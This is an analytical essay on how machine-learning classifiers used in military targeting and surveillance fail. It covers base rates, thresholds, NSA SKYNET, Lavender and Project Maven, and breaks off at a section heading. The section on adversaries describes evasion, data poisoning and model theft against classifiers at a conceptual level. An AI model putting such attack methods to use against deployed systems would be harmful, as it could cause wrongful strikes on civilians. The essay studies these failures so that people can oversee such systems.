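# Machine learning classifiers in military targeting and surveillance: how they fail, how they are attacked, and how they can be overseen

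## How a learned classifier enters a decision about a person

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a phone record, to a category, usually with a score attached. In machine learning, developers fit the program to examples instead of writing rules for telling, say, a truck from a bus. Armed forces, intelligence services and police use classifiers to pick out vehicles, buildings, faces and suspects from far more footage and records than their analysts could go through by hand. They watch, detain or kill people based partly on the results.

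More than 100,000 personnel already use the Maven Smart System, a US military platform that grew out of an image-recognition programme called Project Maven (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Whether such systems spare civilians is disputed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that software that advises commanders may help avoid or reduce civilian harm if people design and use it appropriately. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Project Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This finding about one programme is compatible with the ICRC's position, which concerns what good tools could do.

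### From labelled examples to a score

Most of these classifiers are built with supervised learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, divides supervised learning into a training stage and a deployment stage. In training, the developers start with examples that people have already labelled, such as pictures marked "truck" or "bus". The model, the part of the program that does the sorting, contains adjustable numbers called parameters, anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions of them. For each example, the model produces a score for every category. A formula called the loss function measures how far those scores are from the correct label, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. After many rounds, the developers usually test the model, then deploy it on new inputs that nobody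 has labelled.

In a typical image classifier the last step works as follows. The model computes a raw number z for each of its K categories and converts these numbers into scores:

score of category k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's score. The loss is about 0.1 when that score is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1, and training changes the parameters more in the second case.

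This procedure does not separate the patterns the developers wanted from those that happened to be in the data. Lohn (2020) makes this point about human biases in particular in *Hacking AI*. If most of the training pictures of missile launchers show them on sand, the classifier will probably treat sand as evidence of a launcher. The quantity of data is a poor guide to which patterns a classifier has learned. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace advertises an anti-tank missile whose software learned from more than 800,000 frames. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate that this would be less than ten hours of footage at cinema speed, and ask whether that is enough for a weapon. The comparison is a bit rough, since well-chosen stills vary far more than consecutive frames of film, and they grant that the developers probably chose with care, but we can't know from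 the number of frames what they showed.

A classifier's score measures how well an input matches the learned patterns for one category compared with the others available. Although it looks like a percentage, it is not necessarily the chance that the answer is right. Lohn ran a photograph of Healy Hall, a grand old building at Georgetown University, through a common image classifier, which gave "castle" 85.8%, "palace" 3.17% and "monastery" 2.4%. The classifier had no category for universities, so it could only score the building as something else. Lohn then altered the picture so slightly that people would struggle to notice, and the same classifier gave "triceratops" 99.9%. A score can serve as a probability if someone has checked that, for example, about 80% of the cases scoring around 0.8 were correct. Engineers call a model that passes this check calibrated, and the result applies only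 to cases like the ones they checked.

### The threshold and the four outcomes

Before a classifier system can flag anything, someone must choose a threshold, the minimum score at which the system treats an input as a match or a target. In a hypothetical example, one such system scans 1,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers, and flags every vehicle that scores 0.8 or more.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
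|---|---|---|
| Launcher (100) | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Other vehicle (900) | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives |

The system classifies 945 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so a vendor could fairly report 94.5% accuracy. But an officer works from the list of 135 flagged vehicles, and 45 of those, one in three, are not launchers. The share of flagged cases that are correct, here 67%, is called precision. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the whole population that belongs to the category sought, which is a generous 10% in this example.

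Raising the threshold to 0.95 might leave 70 launchers and 9 other vehicles on the list. Precision would rise to 89%, but the classifier would miss 30 launchers instead of 10. As long as some buses score higher than some launchers, every threshold involves a trade between missed launchers and false alarms. A commander whose troops are under missile fire has reason to set the threshold low, while bus drivers would want it high. Training cannot determine the right threshold, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

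### Objects in images, people in records

Two broad kinds of system matter for targeting and surveillance. Detectors are classifiers that also show where an object is in an image, usually by drawing a box around it. Armies run them on drone video and satellite pictures to find tanks, aircraft, weapons or soldiers. The other kind of system scores people using their phone calls, messaging records, locations and social media contacts. Israel's Lavender, the best-known example, reportedly ranks individuals by a risk score based partly on calling patterns and frequent changes of residence. Wood and colleagues draw this account from press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

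An analyst can often catch a detector's error by looking at the image. If the detector has drawn its box around a bus, an analyst with a sharp enough picture and enough time can see the bus. An analyst cannot identify a militant by looking at phone records in the same way. The analyst has to investigate, and the evidence may be the same records that produced the score.

Labels for people are also weaker than labels for objects such as trucks, because they can rest on suspicion rather than on what a picture shows. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes systems that nominate a person as a target because his daily habits correlate with those of other *suspected* targets. If the earlier suspicions were wrong, the model learns to reproduce them, and testing it against the same list of suspects will not reveal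 the errors.

Some systems mix the families. Gospel, an Israeli system that proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets, uses drone footage as well as intercepted communications and data on people's movements. Face recognition takes images as input, as a detector does, but outputs a name.

### Advice to a human, or a weapon that selects its own target

Most of these programs are decision-support systems, software that recommends an action which a human then accepts or rejects. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without a further human decision. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that, after a person activates such a weapon, it uses force whenever its sensors detect something that matches a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to use machine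 learning; a landmine triggered by weight is one example. The paper expressly excludes decision-support systems from its scope.

Blanchard and Bruun compare what happens when an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system each mistake a civilian for a fighter. The weapon attacks unless something intervenes, while the decision-support system leads to harm only if a human believes its output and acts on it. The safeguards for the weapon are therefore limits set in advance on target types, area and duration, along with some way to call it off. For the decision-support system, much depends on whether its users can challenge or disregard its output.

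The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* points out that the same type of target-recognition program could control a weapon or merely inform the people who do. Some equipment can do both, such as the American Patriot air-defence system. In its manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage the selected target, and in its "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. The role a system plays can depend more on policy than on engineering. The Pentagon distinguishes autonomous weapons, operator-supervised autonomous weapons (which a human watches and can stop) and semi-autonomous weapons (which engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected). According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but their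 users run them as semi-autonomous weapons, and an operator makes the final decision. The Pentagon was reviewing its definitions in July 2026.

International negotiators have concentrated on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva gave an expert group two years to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and postponed deciding whether it would be binding (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Their working definition does not cover a program that only proposes a name or a building to an officer, however much the officer relies on it.

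### One decision, stage by stage

Suppose a drone films a truck that may be a launcher. The decision begins with two rounds of data collection. Months or years earlier, somebody gathered and labelled the training images, and today somebody chose the road, camera and altitude. The detector draws a box around the truck and gives "launcher" a score of, say, 0.86. The threshold is 0.8, so the box appears on an analyst's screen. At 0.79 it would not have appeared, and quite possibly nobody would have looked at the truck. In a system built like this, people review only the flagged cases, so they can catch false positives but have little chance of catching false negatives.

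The analyst then compares the flag with other intelligence, and an officer has to decide whether an attack would be lawful. In the ICRC's view, the law requires humans, not the system they use, to make that judgement. The software has already influenced the review by determining which trucks the analyst saw, and perhaps in what order. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants, can also affect the decision. If the officer approves, the result here is a missile strike. With a scoring system run by police, it might be an arrest or closer surveillance, which then generates more data about the same person.

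The last stage is assessment. Blanchard and Bruun condense published military doctrines into a cycle of four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission, and assessing the attack. They stress that in practice the phases overlap and feed back into one another. An honest assessment is how people would learn that the truck was carrying vegetables, and it might help improve the next model.

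In 2019, during a US raid near Barisha in Syria, Project Maven's software detected a vehicle carrying a farm worker and two friends, and a ground commander then called in an attack. The friends died and the worker lost his right arm. American officials turned down the worker's claim, and the Pentagon later reviewed the case again but did not publish the results, according to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, a summary of reporting by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars. This order of events does not establish that the detection caused the commander's decision, and without those results outsiders have no good way of finding out.

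### Who might want the classifier to be wrong

An opponent can also cause errors deliberately. To judge how likely that is, security researchers write a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by these three things. An attacker may want the system to give wrong answers, stop working or leak the information it holds. An attacker's knowledge can range from full access to the model and its training data (a "white-box" attack) to almost none ("black-box"). Some attackers can alter training data, while others can only send queries or change what is in front of the camera. A claim that a detector "resists attack" means little without these details.

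Classifiers face three main kinds of attack. In an evasion attack, someone changes an input at the time of use so that the classifier gets it wrong, as Lohn did with Healy Hall. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the training data so that the model later misbehaves. In theft, someone queries a deployed model often enough to build a close copy of it or to recover information about its training data. An attacker can also use the copy to practice evasion in private.

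Evasion and poisoning do not require breaking into the target system, so computer security teams used to looking for intruders may have none to find. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) cites an experiment in which rotating a revolver in a scene was enough to make a vision system classify it as a mousetrap.

The obvious adversary is a combatant who wants to hide, and he can repaint or cover his own vehicle to cause a false negative. An enemy may instead want a false positive that leads to a strike on the wrong people. Waltzman and Szayna imagine an American tank brigade whose vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, and the crews shoot at their own side two miles away, killing six soldiers. They adapted the story from a real incident in which the tanks had no such system. To deceive such a system, an enemy would have to control part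 of the scene and have some idea of what the classifier responds to.

The remaining adversary is an ordinary person who does not want to be tracked, such as a protester, a reporter meeting a source, or someone walking to a clinic. The technical literature also classes this person as an "attacker", and a defence that stops a combatant from hiding tends to stop her too. She can change her glasses or clothes, but she probably has no access to the model. She can avoid a system that scores phone records by leaving her phone at home, but this leaves the same gap in the data as when a bomb-maker does it.

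## Rare targets, thresholds and the people wrongly listed

When one vehicle in ten was a missile launcher, a third of the vehicles on the officer's list were not launchers. Programs that score a whole population search for much rarer targets. In a hypothetical territory of 2.3 million people, of whom 30,000 (about one in 77) are fighters, a classifier can label almost everyone correctly and still produce a list on which half the people are not fighters.

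### Bayes' rule and the length of the list

Three numbers determine how many of the people on such a list belong there. The base rate p is the share of the population who are fighters. The detection rate s is the share of fighters whom the system flags, and the false positive rate f is the share of everyone else whom it flags. Among N people, the system flags s × p × N fighters and f × (1 − p) × N others. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the precision, and N cancels out:

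precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

This is a case of Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Testing a classifier on known fighters gives s, the chance that a fighter is flagged. An officer with a list needs the chance that a flagged person is a fighter, and can't calculate it without p.

Suppose the system detects 90% of the fighters, or 27,000 people. If f is 1%, it also flags 22,700 of the 2.27 million others, so about 54% of the people on the list are fighters. If f is 10%, a vendor could truthfully call the system 90% accurate on both fighters and civilians, but it would flag 227,000 civilians, and only about 11% of the people on the list would be fighters.

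The rule is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds that a flagged person is a fighter = p/(1 − p) × s/f

Before any flag, the odds are about 1 to 76. A flag from the first system multiplies them by 90, to roughly 1.2 to 1. A flag from the second system multiplies the original odds by only 9, to about 1 to 8.

A further check multiplies the odds again if its mistakes are independent of the classifier's. Suppose analysts checked the first system's list against a different kind of evidence, and passed 90% of the fighters but only 10% of the others. That would leave 24,300 fighters and 2,270 others, a precision of 91%. If the analysts used the same phone records that had produced the scores, they would probably repeat many of the classifier's mistakes.

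### What a lower threshold adds

The threshold determines both s and f. The table below assumes that fighters' scores and everyone else's follow separate bell curves of the same width, spaced so that the middle row matches the first system above.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 21,000 | 9,000 | 2,270 | 90% |
| Middle | 27,000 | 3,000 | 22,700 | 54% |
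| Loose | 29,250 | 750 | 113,500 | 20% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one adds 2,250 fighters and 90,800 other people. Only about 2% of the added names are fighters, although precision for the whole list is still 20%. People who score just above a threshold are less likely to be fighters than the precision of the whole list suggests. Even under the strict threshold, where 90% of the people listed are fighters, someone who scores just above it has about a 58% chance of being one.

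If a commander considers wrongly flagging a civilian k times as bad as missing a fighter, he should set the threshold so that a person is flagged only when the probability that they are a fighter exceeds k/(k + 1). For k = 9, that is 90%. Each person must meet this standard given their own score, so it isn't enough for the list to be 90% correct on average.

### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

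In 2012, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to identify al-Qaeda couriers from their phone use. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces their leaked slides. The analysts began with about 55 million "selectors", identifiers of phones that had appeared in Pakistan and nowhere outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. They computed 80 features for each selector and noticed, for example, that couriers' phones connected to more cell towers than typical Pakistani phones, because couriers travelled more.

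The developers had seven positive examples, each a pair of phone and SIM numbers used by a courier. They held out one pair at a time, trained the model on the other six, and compared the held-out pair's score with the scores of random Pakistani selectors, which they assumed belonged to innocent people. Their first model measured how similar each phone was to the average courier's. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, it flagged 20% of the random selectors. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reduced the false positive rate to 0.18%, and extra training examples reduced it to 0.008%.

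Even these small rates produce thousands of false positives when applied to 55 million selectors. The higher one gives about 99,000, as Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculated, and the lower one gives 4,400. Nextgov counted false positives as people, but one person may use several selectors. The number of courier phones in the country is unknown. If there were 1,000, the better model would flag 500 of them along with 4,400 others, for a precision of about 10%. If there were 100, precision would be about 1%.

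A deeper problem is that seven examples are too few to establish the rates. Missing half of them means finding three or four, and if a model finds four, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 18% to 90%. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because the analysts measured it at the threshold that misses half the couriers, and that threshold depends on the score of roughly one phone, the middle courier's. If the analysts had known of seven different couriers, the 0.18% might have been 0.02% or 2%.

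Seven pairs of numbers may also represent fewer than seven independent cases. When the analysts grouped phones by similarity, the al-Qaeda phones mostly stayed together. If some of them belonged to the same man, or to men who travelled the same routes, the training data practically included the held-out phone. Early experiments also had error rates of 10–20%, but the same approach did much worse when the innocent phones used for comparison were ones that had stayed in the region, which is the group the system would have to search.

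The analysts found the extra examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The model was trained to recognise couriers partly by how their phones travel, so it was now learning the analysts' idea of suspicious travel along with whatever couriers really do. This way of choosing examples does not by itself explain the lower false positive rate, if the analysts again tested on the seven original pairs. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by each courier's place in the ranking, got slightly worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

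The ranking did contain some information. The error table in the ACLU's *SKYNET courier detection via machine learning* shows that 6 of the 100 highest-scoring selectors were already under NSA surveillance, compared with an average of 0.13 in a random hundred. That is useful if someone then investigates the other 94. But it is weak evidence of how many of them were couriers, because the NSA monitors people for many reasons, and phones that resemble those in its own reports are probably more likely to be under surveillance already.

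Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Reporters who cover conflict travel to the same places as couriers. The features could not distinguish the two jobs, but the analysts could have, because his employer's name was on the same slide.

Patrick Ball, a data scientist who studies human rights abuses, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in the training, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. Holding out each courier did keep the analysts from testing on the same phones they had trained on, which would have been the crudest mistake. The claim in the title goes much further than the slides, which mention no strike and call the results preliminary. The slides are good evidence that the method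 was too weak to support a decision to kill anyone, but they contain no evidence that it was used to make one.

### Lavender and the army's denial

Israel's Lavender is the case where reporters have linked a score to large numbers of deaths. The most detailed account is Abraham's (2024) *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian site +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. He interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI targeting.

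By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. In earlier wars, intelligence staff had built a case by hand against each of a few dozen senior targets. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, which made far too many targets to investigate by hand. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, mostly as suspected junior militants. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army allowed them to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence, even though it knew that about 10% of the people on them had been marked in error.

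In a written reply to The Guardian, Israel's military, the IDF, denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether somebody is one. It said the program was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently. However, the IDF does not appear to deny that it uses digital technology to produce targets on a large scale, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

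The denial that any program predicts membership is hard to believe. In 2023, before the war, the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence corps, lectured at Tel Aviv University on a tool that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said in a recording that Abraham obtained. He didn't name Lavender, but three people familiar with the systems separately told The Washington Post that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to a militant group (the NZ Herald reprinted the investigation).

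The claim about independent examination differs because it concerns what the directives require. Officers can break a directive, or their superiors can relax it, without changing the written text.

### What the labels measure

Labels for people often rest on suspicion because there is no reliable list of fighters. Armed groups don't publish their membership, and the category has no clear boundary. One of Abraham's sources asked whether a man counts as a Hamas operative if he helps the group with all sorts of things but takes no salary, or if he used to belong and has left.

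The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), describes Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning, drawing on press investigations. The developers have some confirmed militants and a great many people about whom they know nothing. The model learns to separate the confirmed cases from everyone else, and ranks the rest by their resemblance to those cases. In the simplest version of the theory, the confirmed militants are a random sample of all militants. If c is the share of militants whom the army has already confirmed, then

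P(confirmed militant | records) = c × P(militant | records)

The model estimates the left-hand side. Dividing that estimate by c gives the probability that a person is a militant, but c depends on the total number of militants, which the army was also trying to find out. Without c, the model can rank people by their resemblance to the known cases but can't give the probability that any one of them is a militant.

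The random-sample assumption probably fails too. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives. If so, the confirmed cases would tend to be people important enough to have been tracked, and the army used a model of those people to find junior operatives it had not tracked.

The training labels were also loose. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" broadly, including employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. These workers' phone use resembles that of civilians in many ways. When they are included as positive examples, the model learns to count some ordinary patterns of communication as evidence of militancy when it scores the whole population.

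The classifier therefore has to rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the army wants to know. A book by Unit 8200's commander, which describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender, suggests features such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. These are sensible clues, since a man in hiding does change phones, but their value depends on how rarely other people do the same. Suppose 60% of fighters and 5% of others change phones that often in peacetime. Changing phones then multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by 12. If war makes half of the others do it too, it multiplies the odds by only 1.2, which makes the clue nearly useless. One source told Abraham that Palestinians change phones all the time in war.

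Proxies also determine who is wrongly listed. According to the officers, Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. An average error rate does not show that a fighter's brother who inherits his phone is far more likely to be wrongly listed than someone with no connection to a fighter.

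### Who measured the 90 percent

The 90% figure comes from the army. Before the lists received general approval, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected, and found that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. Nobody outside the army has published the sample or repeated the check.

The "90% accurate" figure must be precision, because the staff sampled people whom the system had already selected. It implies about 3,700 wrong names among 37,000. Two other readings would be less favourable to the army. If the figure meant the share of all people classified correctly, the system would be less accurate than a program that flags nobody, which is correct about 98.7% of people in the hypothetical territory. If it meant the share of civilians the system cleared, precision could be around 11%.

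Chance variation in a sample of that size is fairly small. If the staff checked 300 names and confirmed 270, the margin of error would be three or four percentage points either way. Their definition of a correct name matters more. Abraham describes the check as one of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere describes the other 10% as people who were not in its military wing at all. The first test is broader. Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers and clerks, and a checker using that test would confirm them too. If one in six of the confirmed names belonged to such a person, 75% of all the names checked would be actual fighters. The checkers may also have relied on some of the same files and phone data as the model, so they would tend to confirm its mistakes.

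The figure also applies to only one threshold at one time. B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold, under pressure from superiors who "really shouted at us", and that the number of people marked depended on where the army set the bar for a Hamas operative. As the hypothetical table shows, names added by lowering the threshold can be wrong much more often than the average. The true number of fighters is uncertain, but if Hamas and Islamic Jihad had, for example, only 30,000 between them, even a perfect ranking would put 7,000 other people on a list of 37,000, and precision could not exceed 81%. Multiplying the size of the peak list by the error rate from an early sample therefore gives only a rough idea of how many people were wrongly listed.

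Even when the name is correct, someone else may have the phone. The officers said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from men who had handed their phones to a son, an older brother or someone else. Checking whether the named man belonged to Hamas would not catch these mistakes. If the name is right in 90% of cases and the phone is still with its owner in 90% of those, the phone is with a real operative in 81% of cases.

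The best argument for the system is that it is more accurate than the people it replaced. B., who criticised the bombing policy, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, made a human-led process more accurate and reduced collateral damage. Either could be right about the error *rate*, but checking would require the error rate of analysts working on similar cases without Lavender, which neither the army nor its critics have published.

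The comparison would not settle whether the system reduced harm, because the number of targets changed as well. A team that investigates 50 people and is wrong about 20% of them lists 10 people wrongly. A system with half that error rate and 37,000 names lists 3,700 people wrongly. The central argument of *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) is that better accuracy in a single strike created the conditions for vastly more strikes. An analyst writing for the British defence institute RUSI at first argued that such models played a limited role in targeting. After the reports on Lavender, the analyst judged in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the evidence pointed more to speed than to accuracy. A defender could reply, as one American supporter of the technology told the Post, that finding enemy capabilities faster shortens a war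 and so reduces casualties, though the Gaza war had already lasted 14 months when the Post published this.

Precision also leaves out everyone who was near the target. Abraham's sources said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks and preferred to attack these men at home. The IDF denies that it carries out strikes when the expected civilian harm is excessive. One officer gave the example of a house containing one operative and ten civilians. If everyone in such houses dies, 9% of the dead are operatives when Lavender is always right, and 8% when it is right 90% of the time. Under a policy like that, improving the classifier would hardly change who dies, while lowering the limit on civilian deaths would change it a great deal.

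### Twenty seconds or five hours

B.'s account of the human review drew the most attention. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and only had to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women in their ranks. He felt he had "zero added value" apart from being a stamp of approval.

If half the false positives in the hypothetical case were women, a 20-second check that removed them would cut false positives from 22,700 to 11,350 and raise precision from 54% to 70%. It would not make a wrongly listed male civilian any less likely to stay on the list.

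A later Post investigation in the NZ Herald, based on interviews with more than a dozen people, found that vetting a target from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite that investigation in a footnote and conclude that the early accounts of review in seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders chose to accept.

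The Post's evidence is more mixed than the footnote suggests. At the start of the war, the army reduced the human-derived intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One soldier said that in some cases poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which matches B.'s account. The range of three minutes to five hours covers Gospel's buildings as well as Lavender's people, so it doesn't show how long was typically spent on a junior suspect.

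The two accounts are compatible if practice varied between units and from week to week, which seems the most likely explanation. Abraham's sources disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while another said everyone Lavender had marked entered the home-tracking systems a few weeks into the war. The "20 seconds" figure is therefore good evidence of what some officers did in the early weeks, but not of the average across the war. Kahn and colleagues are right that commanders chose the level of confidence they would accept, but this doesn't contradict the officers' testimony. Commanders who accept a 10% error rate for junior targets have little reason to require a longer review. One intelligence source defended the practice to Abraham by saying that an officer's time was worth spending only on senior commanders.

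Longer reviews would have taken a lot of staff time, but they were possible. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If 100 of them had spent twelve hours a day only reviewing names, they could have given each of 37,000 names an hour in about a month. At 20 seconds a name, the same 100 people would have finished in about two hours. Removing the second human source also made the list less accurate. Under the odds formula, if that source alone would have multiplied the odds by 9, dropping it took the hypothetical list from 91% correct back to 54%.

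The dispute continued in September 2026, when the Israeli army rejected the testimony in *NAZA*, a documentary based on conversations with 24 anonymous military and intelligence insiders (CNA, *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza*, 2026). In late November, Ben Daniel was still writing of targets approved "in seconds". The army has not released any records of when officers opened and approved each file. If its software kept them, they could settle much of the argument over review times.

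## Outdated data and unfamiliar conditions in AI-assisted strikes

A classifier can fail badly when its input is unlike its training examples, even if nobody is trying to fool it and its targets are common. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a system and the data it processes in use. Snow, a new camera, a steeper viewing angle or a later year can cause it. Military records about buildings go wrong in a similar way, because an entry that was true when an analyst wrote it becomes false when the occupants change. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles struck the southern city of Minab and hit a primary school that a military database still listed as a military site.

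### Accuracy in the desert and in the snow

The accuracy that a vendor reports is an average over the images in a test. If those images come from several conditions, such as desert and snow, then

accuracy = w_1 × a_1 + w_2 × a_2 + …

where each w is the share of the images taken in one condition and each a is the accuracy in that condition. Suppose a tank detector gets 95% of desert images right and 30% of snowy ones. On a test set that is 98% desert, it scores 93.7%. In a northern winter, when 80% of the images show snow, the same program scores 43%, although nobody has touched it.

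The usual way of testing a detector tends to hide how poorly it performs in unfamiliar conditions. Developers collect one large set of images, train on most of it and test on a random portion they held back. The test images therefore share the terrain, season and cameras of the training images. If the collection contains no snow, adding another 100,000 test images from it won't show how the detector performs in snow.

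Snow changes how the inputs look. A shift can also change how common the targets are. A threshold that worked where one vehicle in ten was a launcher produces mostly false alarms where only one in a thousand is. Or a shift can change what an input means, as when civilians begin changing phones as often as fighters do. This last kind of shift is the hardest to notice because the inputs look familiar, and only new, correctly labelled cases will reveal it.

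One might hope that a detector would at least give low scores to things it has never seen. Often it doesn't, and the arithmetic of the scores helps explain why. With two categories, the score for "launcher" depends only on the gap d between the model's two raw numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A gap of 2 gives a score of 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98, and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997. In many common networks, the raw numbers keep growing as an input moves further from the training examples in some direction, and the gap usually grows with them. A very strange input can therefore get a higher score than a typical launcher. Training doesn't prevent this, because it reduces the loss only on the examples supplied. Raising the threshold is weak protection, because a strange input can still score above it.

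*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Tucker, 2021) describes an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program trained on data from one sensor, which viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The Air Force then gave the program data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program's scores implied that it was right 90% of the time, but it was actually right about 25% of the time. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. His figures are round numbers and do not come from a published test, but the gap is too wide to be explained by rounding.

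The best-known accuracy figures for Project Maven come from the journalist Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024). Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven's detectors were correct about 60% of the time, and under 30% in snow. People also find tanks harder to spot in snow, so a fair comparison would need the soldiers' accuracy on the same snowy images. The figures are almost three years old, and today's detectors are probably better, but a detector trained on snowy images can still fail on other terrain missing from its training data.

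Training a model on footage from the place where it will be used reduces the problem of unfamiliar terrain. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that the early Project Maven models sent to Somalia in 2017 had first trained on thousands of hours of drone video from that country. But the models can still fail when conditions change after the footage is recorded, for example when new vehicles come into use or half the people in a village flee.

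### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven was meant to combine drone video, radar, satellite images and text so that the military could find and track targets faster. Google was its first big technology partner and left in 2018 after protests over its role in targeting. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over the work. Its Maven Smart System puts the feeds on a single display, where planners can also compare possible targets. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon used the system to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons to attack them.

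People use "Maven" to mean both the detectors and the platform, which can fail in different ways. A detector fails when, for example, it classifies a bus as a tank. If a record is false, the platform can lead to a terrible strike even when it displays the record exactly as an analyst entered it.

By 2026 the platform also included Claude, a language model (a program trained on text that can summarise documents and answer questions) made by Anthropic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not create targets directly and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both could be true if Claude picked and ranked entries from an existing list.

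Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, which reprints a Guardian report, includes a US official's account of how such a list is made. Specialised analysts designate a building as a possible target years in advance, with several layers of oversight. Once in the database, the entry may go unreviewed until someone considers a strike. Planners then generate target lists from the database in Maven, sometimes with Claude's help, and adjust them to favour targets that are, for example, closer or more likely to be destroyed, criteria that don't establish whether a building is still military.

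The claimed gains in speed are large. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) reported that, with Maven, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps could match a targeting cell that had needed about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), US forces in Iran hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes.

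Many people worked in parallel to reach a thousand targets a day, and much of the list existed before the war, so the average of one target every 86 seconds is not the time anyone spent on each. But at this scale, as with Lavender's lists, even a small error rate produces many errors. If civilians have moved into one in every 1,000 buildings since they were listed, an army that strikes 13,000 of them will hit 13 such buildings on average.

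### How a school stayed on the target list

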